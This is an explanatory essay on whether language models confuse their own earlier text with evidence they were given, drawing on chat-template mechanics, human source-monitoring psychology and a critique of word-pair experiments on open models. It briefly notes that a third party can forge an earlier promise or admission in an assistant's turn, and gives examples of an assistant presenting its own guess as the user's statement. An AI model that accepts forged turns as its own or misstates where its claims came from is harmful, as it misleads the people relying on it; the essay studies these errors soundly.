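# Whether language models confuse their own text with the evidence they were given

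## What counts as the model's own text and what counts as evidence

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes how likely each possible next token is given the tokens so far, emits one, and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. During a conversation, the text that the model continues includes the user's messages, any documents or search results the assistant has looked up, and everything the assistant has written so far. Assistants sometimes mix these up, for instance by presenting their own earlier guess as something the user said, much as people sometimes remember an imagined event as one they witnessed. Identifying this mistake requires deciding which text counts as the model's own, and the transcript alone is not always enough to decide that.

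### One sequence, read again for every reply

Language models, whether or not they have been trained to chat, "continue a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software for running models. The user sees an exchange of messages, which the developer handles as a list where each entry has a role and some content. A short piece of code called the chat template turns that list into one string. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* prints such a string for Qwen3, a family of open models. Each message starts with a special marker and the name of the role, followed by the words and a closing marker. The string ends with the header of an assistant message that has no answer in it yet, and the model produces a reply because that is what comes next after such a header.

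These headers are the role labels. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, defines a message's role as the field that "specifies the source of each message". It has five values: system (OpenAI itself), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant and tool. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a web search or an order lookup, and its output comes back as a new message under the tool label. The application generates the labels, not the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, call this surrounding program the harness, which is its common name. It passes user input and tool results to the model and carries the model's tokens out.

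The model retains nothing of the conversation from one reply to the next. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", so a developer who wants a second turn resends the first, including the assistant's reply. Some services store the history for the developer, but the model still has to process it, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input each time. When an assistant refers back to its answer of two turns ago, it is reading a transcript rather than recalling the act of writing, as a person might. Its own words and the user's have the same form in that transcript. As Li and colleagues point out, only the role header and any formatting the template adds tell them apart.

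### What the context holds and what drops out of it

The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next word. Anthropic's *Context windows* includes in it the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), every message, tool results, documents, tool definitions, and the reply being written. Self-generated content is the text the model wrote, such as its earlier answers, its summaries and notes, and its reasoning, which is the working text many current models write before an answer. Users often see only a summary of this reasoning, or none of it. Supplied evidence is the rest of the context, which came from outside the model.

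A model also draws on parametric memory, the knowledge that training left in its weights (the numbers inside the network). Anthropic contrasts the context, a "working memory", with the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Parametric memory doesn't appear in the transcript and has no label. If a model with no documents writes that Paris is the capital of France, it has no passage to cite. Once written, the sentence is part of the context and counts as self-generated content.

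Role labels do not always show whether the model wrote a piece of text or was given it as evidence. OpenAI also defines the user role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so a user message can contain a retrieved document that the user has never seen. If an assistant saves notes to a file and later opens the file with a tool, its own words come back under the tool label.

Then there is the matter of what survives from one turn to the next. Answers normally do. Reasoning may or may not, and it depends on the product:

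- Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning by default from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward in those two lines, and strips it on their predecessors. On the newest Claude models, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds a complication: a switch of model in mid-conversation can hide it. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so it answers without it, and the reasoning reappears when the conversation returns to Fable.
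- With GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the default became to reuse the available reasoning from all turns. The company's earlier models default to the current turn only. Developers can change the setting.
- DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* leaves earlier reasoning out of the next turn unless the model called a tool along the way, in which case the developer must send it back in every later turn.
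- vLLM, a program for running open models, drops old reasoning for models that use OpenAI's Harmony message format, because those models expect it to disappear once a final answer exists.

Whether a model can see how it arrived at an earlier answer depends on the model, the settings and sometimes whether it called a tool.

The evidence a model was given can also be removed from its context. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, OpenAI cuts the history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts are still available to the model. Anthropic offers "compaction", which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary, and Anthropic's *Context editing* lets developers clear old tool results. Once a document has been cleared, the model's paraphrase may be the only trace of it left in the context. The model then cannot check its words against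 the evidence, however well it reads the labels.

### Three questions about one delivery date

Suppose a customer tells a shop's assistant that they ordered a lamp on Monday with standard shipping, and asks whether they should be home this week. The assistant has no tracking data. In its reasoning, it assumes that standard shipping takes about four days, and it answers that the lamp arrives on Friday. The customer next asks which bulb fits. When they then ask for help planning the week, the assistant writes, "as you told me, it arrives on Friday".

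Whose claim is the Friday? That depends on which of three things one is asking.

**Assigned role** is the source that the role label gives a text, regardless of who wrote it. The date first appears under the assistant label, which is correct. If the harness had mistakenly filed that answer under the user label, "as you told me" would be a correct reading of a faulty transcript. This possibility is important to consider when users report such errors in deployed assistants.

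**Authorship** means which person or model produced the text. Here the model did, so authorship and role agree, but they can differ. OpenAI allows developers to send "assistant" messages "that were not actually generated by the assistant". Text that someone else places in the assistant's turn, for the model to continue as if the model had written it, is called prefill. The other author can also be a model. Anthropic provides for conversations in which another company's model takes a turn and Claude then continues.

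The **source used** is the document, message or stored knowledge that determined what the answer says. In the last message, the model may have copied the date from its first answer, taken it from its old reasoning (if the product keeps that in the context), or worked it out again from the customer's "Monday" and its parametric knowledge of shipping times. A reader can't tell which from the transcript alone. An experimenter could change "Friday" to "Thursday" in the first answer, leave the rest alone and run the last turn again. If the new reply contains "Thursday", the first answer was the source, or at least a decisive part of it. If it still contains "Friday", the date came from somewhere else.

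The example is a little untidy, as real cases are. The customer contributed to the guess, which started from their "Monday". And if the product has dropped the reasoning by the third turn, only a flat statement that the lamp arrives on Friday remains. The label still identifies that statement as the assistant's, so the model has enough information to avoid saying "as you told me", but not enough to say that Friday was only an estimate.

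### Four failures and how to test for each

Small changes to the delivery story produce four different failures, which people often describe with the same word, confusion.

| Failure | What happened | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting its own text to the user or a document | The assistant guessed the day; the customer never named one | "As you told me, it arrives on Friday" |
| Crediting a document with knowledge from the weights | The shop's shipping page is in the context but gives no delivery times | "According to the shipping page, it arrives on Friday" |
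| Accepting inserted text as its own | A developer's program put the date in an assistant message | "As I worked out earlier, it arrives on Friday" |
| Labelling its own text correctly but trusting it too much | The assistant guessed the day | "As I said, it arrives on Friday, so take the day off" |

**Crediting its own text to the user or a document.** In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) warn that an assistant that cannot tell its output from the user's words will treat its own mistakes as facts the user provided. They test for this with word pairs, so that they know for certain where each word came from. For some pairs, the model receives both words and repeats the second. For others, it receives only the first word and makes up the second. They then ask the model where each second word came from, either straight away or after the whole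 list. Both kinds of pair are necessary because a model that always answered "from outside" would get every supplied word right.

A direct question may still miss the error in the delivery story, where the assistant named a source without being asked. To catch that error, an experimenter would have to let the model make a guess, continue the conversation on other topics, and search the later replies for phrases like "you told me". A model could plausibly do well on direct questions about sources but badly on this test.

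Li and colleagues instead place the same text in an assistant, user or system message and ask the model who wrote it. Only the header and its formatting vary, so the test isolates how the model responds to the assigned role. It does not measure authorship, and they state explicitly that the text in the model's role need not be text the model generated.

**Crediting a document with knowledge from the weights.** An assistant may cite a shipping page for a Friday delivery date that it actually got from its weights. Asking who wrote the text doesn't reveal this, because the knowledge had no author or position in the context. Instead, one can remove the page, or edit it to promise delivery in seven days, and see whether the answer changes. If the assistant still cites the page for Friday, the date did not come from the page. Checking the claim against the page catches the error when the page gives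 no delivery time. But if the page gives four days, which also means Friday, and the model would have written Friday without it, the citation is correct and the account of where the answer came from may still be false.

This failure overlaps with crediting the model's own text to a document. The four-day figure came from the weights, but once the assistant had written it in its reasoning, it was also self-generated text. A test that separates the two therefore uses a new conversation, where the model has no earlier answer to copy, and accounts for any reasoning the model writes before it replies.

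To test whether a model accepts inserted text as its own, an experimenter keeps the assistant label fixed and varies the author. The assistant message contains the model's own output in one run and someone else's words in another, perhaps words the model would be very unlikely to choose. The experimenter then asks the model whether it wrote the message, or whether it meant what the message says.

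If a model says "I wrote it" about a stranger's sentence placed under the assistant label, it is debatable whether the model has failed. Li and colleagues measure the assigned source because a deployed model has to rely on its context as the record of what it wrote. A developer who inserts an assistant message usually wants the model to go along with it. But someone can also forge an earlier promise or admission in the assistant's name, and then the model should not go along with it. When comparing experiments, this means the same reply can be correct in one that tests assigned role and wrong in one that tests authorship.

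A model can label its own text correctly and still trust it too much. Suppose an assistant guesses, without tracking data, that a customer's lamp will arrive on Friday, and later writes "as I said, it arrives on Friday." This is not source confusion, because the assistant correctly attributes the claim to itself. Its mistake is treating a guess as reliable enough to justify a day off work. The effect on the customer is the same as if the assistant had confused the source, since they still wait at home on Friday for a lamp that may not come.

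The official rules about roles also don't settle how much a model should count its own earlier messages as evidence about a parcel. OpenAI ranks messages by authority and gives assistant and tool messages none, but that ranking governs whose instructions the model should follow.

A test for this failure must first establish that the model identifies the claim as its own. The experimenter then introduces contrary evidence, such as a tracking result with Monday's date, and checks whether the model gives up its claim of Friday as readily as it would if the user had made it, or if nobody had. Clearer labels might stop an assistant from writing "as you told me" about its own claims, but they would not fix this failure. They could make it worse in a model that favours its own words, because the model has to recognise the words as its own before it can favour them.

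## How people confuse imagined and perceived events

People make the same kind of mistake. They tell a joke to the person they heard it from, or they can't remember whether they took a pill this morning or only thought about taking it. Psychologists have studied such errors for decades, and the word-pair test that Ranjan and colleagues gave to models follows a design from their research.

### Memories without source tags

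In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used the term "reality monitoring" for the way people tell memories of perceived events from memories of their own thoughts and fantasies. They argued that people do this by judging what a memory contains. According to Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988), in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory information, such as the sound of a voice, while memories of imagined events tend to have more information about the mental work that went into them, such as the effort of thinking up a word. So someone who remembers how a word sounded will usually conclude that somebody said it. These differences are only averages, and people make mistakes when an imagined event is vivid or a real one is remembered with little sensory detail. People should therefore make more errors the more alike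 the two kinds of memory are.

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay's *Source Monitoring* (1993) sets out a broader framework that covers all kinds of sources, including how people distinguish between two external ones, such as a friend and a newspaper. Johnson and Karen Mitchell summarise it in an encyclopedia article, also called *Source Monitoring*. A memory does not normally include a label of its source. People work out the source from the features that come to mind (what they saw or heard, when and where, what they felt, what they were thinking) and from their beliefs about what memories from different sources are like.

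Most of these judgements are quick, but people are more likely to check when a mistake would have serious consequences. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that day. People also guess from what is plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* points out that they may decide they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Such guesses are often right, since newspapers mostly print what one would expect of them, but people can guess correctly without remembering where they read the statement.

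### Words heard and words imagined

Johnson, Foley and Leach tested the prediction about similarity on 24 students. Each student heard a lab assistant say some words and imagined hearing others. One group imagined the words in their own voices, one in the voice of a second assistant, and one in the voice of the assistant they were listening to. After about three minutes of chat, the students took a surprise test with 30 old words and 30 new ones. For each word, they said whether they had heard it, imagined it, or neither.

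The groups were about equally good at telling old words from new, but they differed in how well they remembered whether they had heard or imagined a word. Students who had imagined their own voice got this right for 89% of the words they recognised, compared with 78% for those who imagined the second assistant and 62% for those who imagined the speaker. The last group said they had heard 44% of the words they had only imagined, and correctly called 34% of them imagined. The groups had only seven to nine members, but a second experiment gave the same result. In it, 15 women each imagined words in both their own voice and the speaker's, and scored 75% with their own voice and 64% with the speaker's.

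Imagining the second assistant's voice presumably takes about as much sensory detail as imagining the speaker's, so if only vividness mattered, the two groups should have scored equally. The group that imagined the speaker's voice did worse, so resemblance to the real source seems to cause confusion beyond the effect of vividness.

Students also tended to credit new words to the assistant rather than to their own imagination. In the own-voice group, they said they had heard 15% of the new words and imagined 2%. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect. People expect to remember thinking of a word themselves, so when they don't, they conclude that it came from someone else.

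Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, tested 45 adults on familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants saw or heard either the whole pair or only its first word. When given only the first word, they supplied the second themselves. They then said the pair aloud or silently to themselves. They recognised the pairs they had completed better than the pairs they had been given whole (89.8% against 82.8%, after a correction for false recognition). But among the completed pairs, they were worse at naming the source when they had heard the first word than when they had read it. This fits the similarity account, because inner speech is more like a heard voice than like printed text. It also means that people can remember an item well without remembering where it came from.

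In the same experiment, people more often took imagined words for perceived ones than the reverse. Psychologists call this an externalising bias, and many studies of healthy people have found it. Its size here is hard to judge because Garrison, Bond and colleagues counted source errors as a share of all errors, including cases where people called an old word new. That share rises when people forget fewer words, and they forgot fewer of the words they had supplied themselves.

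People are better at recognising that they imagined something when imagining it took effort. According to *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task*, they are more likely to mistake an image for something they perceived if it came to mind automatically, because they are then less likely to remember producing it.

### Imagined events, suggested details and word lists

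Imagining something can also change what people believe about their past. In a 1979 experiment that Johnson, Foley and Leach describe, people estimated how often they had seen pictures of familiar objects. Their estimates went up with the number of times they had imagined the pictures, and people with good visual imagery confused imagining pictures with seeing them more than people with poor imagery did.

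In *Imagination Inflation* (1996), Maryanne Garry, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues found a related effect for childhood events. Participants rated how likely it was that various events had happened to them as children. Two weeks later they imagined some of these events, such as tripping and breaking a window with a hand, and then rated the whole list again. Of those who imagined the broken window, 24% became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who did not imagine it. The 12% shows that some ratings rise on a second asking even without imagining. A higher rating is also not the same as a memory, because someone may come to think an event more likely without recalling anything about it.

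In *Source Misattributions and the Suggestibility of Eyewitness Memory* (1994), Maria Zaragoza and Sean Lane showed people slides of an event and later suggested details that the slides had not contained. They then asked participants whether they had seen each detail in the slides or only encountered it afterwards. Some participants claimed to have seen the suggested details, and they did so more often when the details came in questions about the slides than in a written account. A likely reason is that people picture the scene again to answer a question, which gives the suggested detail some of the qualities of something they saw.

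Confidence is a poor guide in such cases. *Qualities of the unreal* (Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus, 1986) describes a study in which hypnotized people were given the suggestion that loud noises had woken them one evening. One of them later said, "I'm positive I heard these noises".

In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott procedure, which James Deese devised in 1959 and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived in 1995, people form false memories without anyone suggesting them. They hear a list of related words, such as "thread", "haystack" and "sharp", but not the word that ties them together, "needle". Many later recall hearing "needle", about as often as they recall words from the middle of the list. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people presumably thought of "needle" while they listened and later mistook the thought for a word on the list. People make the same error with whole sentences.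 After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher, they often remember hearing that he broke it. This is a sensible inference that people make in the ordinary course of understanding a sentence, so they have trouble recognizing it as their own.

### The link with hallucinations

A person who hears a voice when nobody is speaking may be taking their own inner speech for someone else's. If so, hallucinations of this kind are failures of reality monitoring. (In AI, "hallucination" usually means that a model has stated something false, which need not involve any error about sources.)

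The best evidence comes from patients. *Testing continuum models of psychosis* (Garrison, Moseley and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2013 meta-analysis which found that patients with hallucinations more often credited their own items to an outside source than people without them. *Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations* (Bentall, Baker and Havers, 1991) compared hallucinating patients with deluded patients and healthy people. Participants worked out answers to easy and hard clues and listened to other words, and a week later they had to sort their own answers from the words they had heard. There is also some anatomical evidence. In patients with schizophrenia, a shorter paracingulate sulcus, a fold near the front of the brain, is associated with a higher chance of hallucinations, and in healthy people the shape of this fold is related to reality monitoring.

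Patients differ from healthy people in other ways, though, such as taking medication. Patients with schizophrenia also often have trouble telling two external sources apart, so their difficulty may not be specific to telling real events from imagined ones.

Garrison, Moseley and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by testing healthy people. They screened 677 people and tested 25 who were prone to hearing voices and 22 who were not. The groups did not differ in reality monitoring or in externalising bias. In a second experiment with 124 people, proneness to hallucinations was unrelated to how well they remembered which words they had spoken aloud and which they had only thought. The first experiment's groups were small enough that it could easily have missed a small effect, and two earlier studies of healthy people had conflicting results. Still, if weaker reality monitoring made people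 more prone to hallucinations across the whole population, one would expect some sign of it here.

The tests also ask about memories from minutes or days ago, while a hallucinated voice is heard now. Garrison, Bond and colleagues suggest that overlapping processes may handle both, but they infer this from the patient findings. The association between faulty source judgements and hallucinated voices looks solid in patients, but it is still a hypothesis that the faulty judgements cause the voices.

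### How to score source memory

The percentages from the imagined-voice experiment are "identification-of-origin" scores, the share of items recognised as old for which people named the right source. The scores exclude forgotten items so that forgetting isn't counted as source confusion. They do not separate the ability to tell the sources apart from a habit of giving one answer.

Signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Count it as a hit when a person correctly says that an item came from outside, and as a false alarm when they say this about an item they produced themselves. Then:

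- d' = z(hits) - z(false alarms)
- c = -(z(hits) + z(false alarms))/2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is -0.84. Discrimination, d', is 0 for someone who can't tell the sources apart, and rises as they get better at it. Response bias, c, is 0 for someone with no preference for either answer. With hits counted this way, a negative c means the person tends to answer "from outside", and a positive c means they tend to claim things as their own.

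Suppose a test has 50 words that Ana was given and 50 that she made up. She correctly says that 40 of the given words came from outside, but she says the same of 40 words she made up. Her hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 0.8, so d' = 0.84 - 0.84 = 0 and c = -0.84. She can't tell the two sources apart and is biased toward answering "from outside". Ben also gets 40 of the given words right, but he says "from outside" for only 10 of the words he made up. His d' is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and his c is 0. An experiment that reported only accuracy on the given words would show no difference between Ana and Ben, since both score 80%.

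Because z is infinite for proportions of exactly 0 or 1, researchers have to adjust perfect scores slightly. With short tests, the choice of adjustment can change d' a good deal.

The formulas also allow a more detailed analysis of the experiment on imagined voices. The figures below are calculated from the average responses that Johnson and colleagues report, counting only words that students recognised as old. They are approximate because the groups were small and averages hide differences between people.

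| Voice used for imagining | Heard words called "heard" | Imagined words called "heard" | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 91% | 13% | 2.47 | -0.12 |
| A second assistant's | 82% | 23% | 1.65 | -0.09 |
| The speaker's | 83% | 56% | 0.81 | -0.56 |

People who imagined the speaker's voice were about a third as good at telling heard items from imagined ones as people who imagined their own voice. They also leaned much more towards answering "heard", a bias that was slight in the other groups. On these numbers, how far people credit their imaginings to the outside world depends on what the imaginings are like, so it is too strong to say that they do so as a general rule.

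Multinomial models, including a well-known family developed by William Batchelder and David Riefer, also separate item memory from source memory. In a simple version, a person recognises a supplied item with probability D and then remembers its source with probability d. If they recognise the item but have forgotten its source, they guess "from outside" with probability g. The chance that they recognise the item and name the right source is D × (d + (1 - d) × g). Items from the other source and new items provide further equations, and researchers fit the probabilities to all the answers together. The answers don't always determine every probability, so some versions need extra assumptions, such as that people remember both sources equally well.

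### Remembering what a chatbot wrote

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) applied a source-memory test to work done with a language model. The researchers preregistered the study, filing their plan beforehand. They had 184 adults come up with 40 short ideas each for problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence on every idea. The participants did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot, whose text they had to copy and could shorten but not otherwise change. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen, and said whether the idea and the wording had been their own or made with AI.

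Participants remembered the work itself well but were much worse at remembering the source of the ideas, with 65.8% correct overall. The table gives the estimated accuracy for each combination, along with d' and c calculated from those estimates. A hit is an idea made with the chatbot that the person credits to the chatbot.

| Who wrote the sentence | Own ideas credited correctly | Chatbot ideas credited correctly | d' | c |
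|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 92.4% | 37.7% | 1.12 | 0.87 |
| The chatbot | 64.0% | 79.3% | 1.18 | -0.23 |

When participants had written the sentence themselves, they claimed most of the chatbot's ideas as their own. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that mixing one's own work with AI work especially impairs source memory. The d' values suggest a somewhat different reading, because people could tell the two kinds of idea apart about equally well in both rows but leaned towards different answers. The test showed participants only the sentences, not the ideas, so they may have judged who wrote the sentence and assumed that the idea had the same origin. That would produce high scores when one source did both steps and low scores when the sources differed, whatever people remembered about the ideas.

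They were also overconfident. They put their accuracy 12% too high for ideas and 6% too high for sentences.

### How far the comparison with models goes

A model's context is a verbatim record with role labels, and for the 1993 framework this is its most important difference from human memory. The students who imagined a voice had no such record to consult. An assistant that writes "as you told me" about its own guess is more like someone misreading the minutes of a meeting than someone misremembering the meeting. We can therefore infer little from human error rates about how often models will make such mistakes, and when a model makes one with the labels intact, a missing label can't be the cause.

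The comparison with people fits better as the record preserves less about who said what. Suppose the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary that mixes the customer's facts with the assistant's guesses and doesn't mark which is which. The model then has to rely on content and style, as people do, so the prediction about similarity should also apply to it. It should confuse the two more often when its guesses read like the customer's statements. The same prediction can be used to test a model when the labels are still there. If the model makes more errors about text that resembles its own even though the headers are correct, it is relying at least partly on resemblance.

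The prediction about mental effort applies only partly to language models. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, had pairs of students take turns producing single words while others listened. The speakers were later better than the listeners at saying who had produced which word. A model is closer to a listener, because it can only reread its earlier answers. If the product keeps old reasoning in the context, the model has a written record of the work and should be better at spotting its own guesses than when the reasoning is removed. An experimenter can test this by running the same conversation with and without the reasoning. A guess that the model made without writing any reasoning leaves no such record.

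I would not expect the externalising bias to carry over automatically.

The usual explanation for this leaning is that people believe they would remember having thought of something, and there is no obvious reason this would hold for models. Even in people, the leaning can reverse, as it did with the chatbot's ideas. Experiments on models therefore need to measure c in each case.

Parametric memory is more like human memory, since neither keeps a record of where a fact came from. People seem to acquire most of their beliefs without recording the source and to infer it later if someone asks, according to *The effect of disagreement on children’s source memory performance*. Most adults know that Paris is the capital of France but could not say who told them, though they might remember a classroom or an atlas. A model has no such episode in its context, so if it names a source for the fact,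 it is probably guessing from plausibility. It should be most likely to credit a document that looks likely to contain the fact, like the reader who attributes a left-wing opinion to a left-wing newspaper.

Slow checking should help models with some of these errors more than it helps people. Someone who doubts a memory can usually only search for more memories, whereas a model can look for the exact message if it is still in the context. There is no message to find if the fact came from the weights. The model can learn from a failed search that the shipping page doesn't give a delivery time, but not where the four-day figure came from.

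## Experiments that ask models where a word or message came from

A model can look up who said what as long as the message is still in its context. The word-pair test by Ranjan and colleagues requires little more than that. The six open models they tested were good at recognising their own words when asked immediately, but most performed close to chance when asked later.

The models were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4, and Google's Gemma 3 in two sizes, with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each size of Gemma 3 came in an ordinary version and one trained to withstand compression. All of these models are well behind the leading models of late 2026. In each trial, the model either copied a supplied second word or filled a blank with its own, and rated how related the two words were. It also labeled the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rated its confidence in that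 label from 1 to 6.

The model writes out both the second words it was given and the ones it came up with, so both kinds appear in assistant messages. The role label therefore doesn't show where a word came from. To find out, the model has to check whether the user's message contained a word or a blank. Of the three questions in the delivery story, this is the one about authorship, and an intact transcript contains the answer.

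### Asked at once

In the first experiment, the models gave all their answers in one reply or spread them over four consecutive turns. Each model saw 144 supplied words and 144 blanks in each format. All six models identified their own words perfectly in both formats.

High accuracy on the model's own words is less impressive than it sounds, because the blank is only a few lines further up, and a model that tends to answer "internal" will get its own words right even if it can't tell the sources apart. Accuracy on the words supplied by the user is more informative. Llama 3.3 70B got 94.4% of them right in one reply and 100% over four turns. The ordinary 12B Gemma got only 47.9% right over four turns, so it attributed about half of the user's words to itself.

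Some of these errors began when the model failed to copy the word it was given. It might write "chair" when given "cushion". Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination, and it was the strongest predictor of a wrong source judgement. The 12B Gemma made this error on 63.2% of supplied words when it gave all its answers in one reply, and on 10.4% when it gave each answer in a separate turn.

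When a model miscopies a word and then calls it internal, the scoring counts an error, but the judgement is arguably correct. The percentages for the 12B Gemma over four turns imply that it copied 129 words correctly and 15 wrongly. It labelled all 15 miscopied words internal, which is a fair answer because the model had produced those words itself. It also labelled 60 of the correctly copied words internal, and those errors are harder to excuse. The separate turns improved its copying but made its source judgements worse, since in the single-reply format it copied 53 words correctly and labelled none of them internal.

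### Asked after a delay

The second experiment is closer to the tests that psychologists give people. The model first works through all 10 or 20 pairs, half of which have blanks. It then answers a series of source questions, each of which shows only the first word of an earlier pair and asks where the second word came from. Ranjan and colleagues ran each model 200 times in each condition, with and without feedback on its answers.

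Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of about 76% of the supplied words and 38% of their own. Most of the 76% reflects a bias toward answering "external", which they did for 69% of all the words. A program that ignored the transcript and answered "external" on a random 69% of questions would get 69% of the supplied words right and 31% of the models' own. The models beat that by about seven points on each kind, so their higher score on supplied words doesn't show that they remember those words better.

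Discrimination (d') and response bias (c), calculated here from the pooled accuracies, show the same thing. As before, a hit is a supplied word called external, and a negative c means a leaning towards "from outside". (Ranjan and colleagues count hits the other way round, which flips the sign of c.)

| Condition | Supplied words right | Own words right | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 0.42 | -0.51 |
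| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The models differed widely, which the pooled d' of 0.42 does not show. Ranjan and colleagues also calculated d' separately for every run, and without feedback it was near zero for most models. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20.

Those two numbers understate Llama's drop with the longer list, because the maximum possible d' also rose. The adjustment for perfect scores caps d' at about 2.8 with five words of each kind in a run, and at about 3.4 with ten. Llama's score fell from nearly three quarters of the maximum to just under half.

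Ranjan and colleagues suspect that performance depends on how many parameters a model uses at once. Llama 4 has the most parameters of the six models but uses only some of them for each token, and it did about as well as the smaller models on several measures. This explanation may be right, but only one of the six models works this way and only one clearly succeeded, and the two differ in many other ways.

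To explain why the models leaned towards "external", Ranjan and colleagues refer to the human theory that perceived items leave richer traces. Another possible explanation is that the models judged the word shown in the question instead of its missing partner. The question shows the first word of the pair, and the user supplied every first word, so a model that made this mistake would always say "external". The compression-trained 27B Gemma came close to this. In 376 of its 400 runs without feedback it got every one of its own words wrong, and in the other 24 it got every one right, so it seems to have given one answer throughout each run, for whatever reason. The order of the two answer options can't explain the leaning, since the experimenters swapped it and accuracy hardly changed. An experimenter could test whether the models were judging the first word by showing the whole pair in the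 question, or by having the model make up some of the first words.

Copying errors don't explain the poor results either. On supplied words that the models had copied correctly, accuracy without feedback was only 79.1%, and much of that accuracy comes from the same bias in their answers.

The answer format may matter more. The models had to reply with only a judgement and a confidence rating, so they couldn't first find the pair and write it out, as an assistant that reasons before answering could. The near-zero scores measure what these models can do in a single step, and they may be able to recover much more from the transcript if allowed to reason first.

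### What feedback changed

In the feedback condition, each new message began with a note on the model's previous answer. Across all models, the notes removed the leaning toward one answer and closed the gap between the two kinds of word, but overall accuracy stayed at 57% and discrimination fell slightly. Ranjan and colleagues think feedback did more than shift the leaning. Results for individual models partly support this, because some changed a lot, in opposite directions. With 10 pairs, Llama 3.3 70B's discrimination score rose from 2.01 to 2.28, while the ordinary 12B Gemma's fell to -0.95.

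A negative d' means that a model systematically gives the wrong answer. Gemma may have repeated whichever answer the latest feedback gave as correct. With five words of each kind in random order, the next word is of the opposite kind five times in nine, so this strategy does worse than chance, but on its own it would produce a d' of only about -0.3. The order may have been more regular. psychscanner's *Reality Monitoring Task*, a tutorial for the software that ran the experiments, shows the start of a real run in which the first four pairs alternate between blank and supplied. If the source questions alternated too, a model that repeated the last correct answer would be wrong almost every time. Ranjan and colleagues describe the order as random, so this is a guess, but it could be checked against their public data.

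During the first phase, the feedback also included a written source label for each pair, along with a verdict. The message after a supplied pair contained the words "Last trial was a perceived trial type", and pairs with blanks got a matching note. The models did no better overall with these labels, which is perhaps the most discouraging result in the study. A developer who hopes to fix source errors by adding a line about where each item came from can't assume that a model of this size will use it.

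The feedback notes even made copying worse, multiplying the odds of a failed copy by 3.7 with 10 pairs and by more with 20. Ranjan and colleagues warn that feedback loops may amplify the errors they are meant to reduce.

The models' confidence was little help in spotting mistakes. When they answered at once, they were more confident when they were right, but after the delay their average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Without feedback, they were 0.06 points more confident when right, and with feedback they were more confident when wrong by an equally small amount. Llama 3.3 70B showed the clearest split between accuracy and confidence. With feedback and 10 pairs, it became better at naming sources, but a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 34% of the time. Ranjan and colleagues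 attribute this to the model's different confidence in the two kinds of word. On supplied words alone, its confidence tracked its accuracy better with feedback than without.

### Did the early turns drop out of the context?

A possible flaw in the study is that the models were asked about pairs no longer in their context, which they couldn't have looked up. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models in Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own machines, and left the context length at the default. In at least version 0.5.13, when a conversation gets too long, Ollama drops the oldest messages, which in this test are the pairs, and keeps the system prompt and the latest message.

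Ollama's documentation gives two different defaults for context length. One is 4,096 tokens. The other, in Ollama's *Context length*, depends on graphics memory and ranges from about 4,000 to 256,000 tokens. The smaller figure is the one to worry about. A lower default is unlikely, because the release that added support for Llama 4 also raised the default to 4,096, according to notes in NewReleases' *github rjmalagon/ollama-linux-amd-apu v0.6.7*.

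Based on the published prompts, a pair and the model's reply take roughly 50 tokens, a source question and its answer about 40, and a feedback note about 115. The paper prints the instructions only in shortened form, so the estimate of 800 tokens for them could be off by a few hundred. The total count also assumes that each new set of instructions replaces the last one, as psychscanner describes.

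| Condition | Estimated tokens by the end | Fits in 4,096? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pairs, no feedback | 1,700 | Yes |
| 20 pairs, no feedback | 2,600 | Yes |
| 10 pairs, feedback | 3,900 | Barely |
| 20 pairs, feedback | 7,100 | No |

If this estimate is right, the main result still holds. The transcripts without feedback fit easily, and Llama 3.3 70B could hardly have scored as it did if the pairs had been missing.

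With 20 pairs and feedback, however, the context would be full by the time the first source question arrived. Each later question would push out about one pair, leaving only a couple by the last question, so a model's accuracy should fall as the questions go on. Llama 4 shows this pattern. With feedback, its accuracy rose over the course of the questions in the 10-pair condition and fell sharply in the 20-pair condition. Ranjan and colleagues take such differences as signs of how each model manages its context, but the software may have deleted the earlier pairs. If their version of Ollama set the context length by graphics memory, a large enough machine would have avoided the problem. Until someone checks the logs or repeats the runs with a longer context, the source judgements from this condition deserve little weight. The copying failures are more reliable, since the word to copy is always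 in the latest message.

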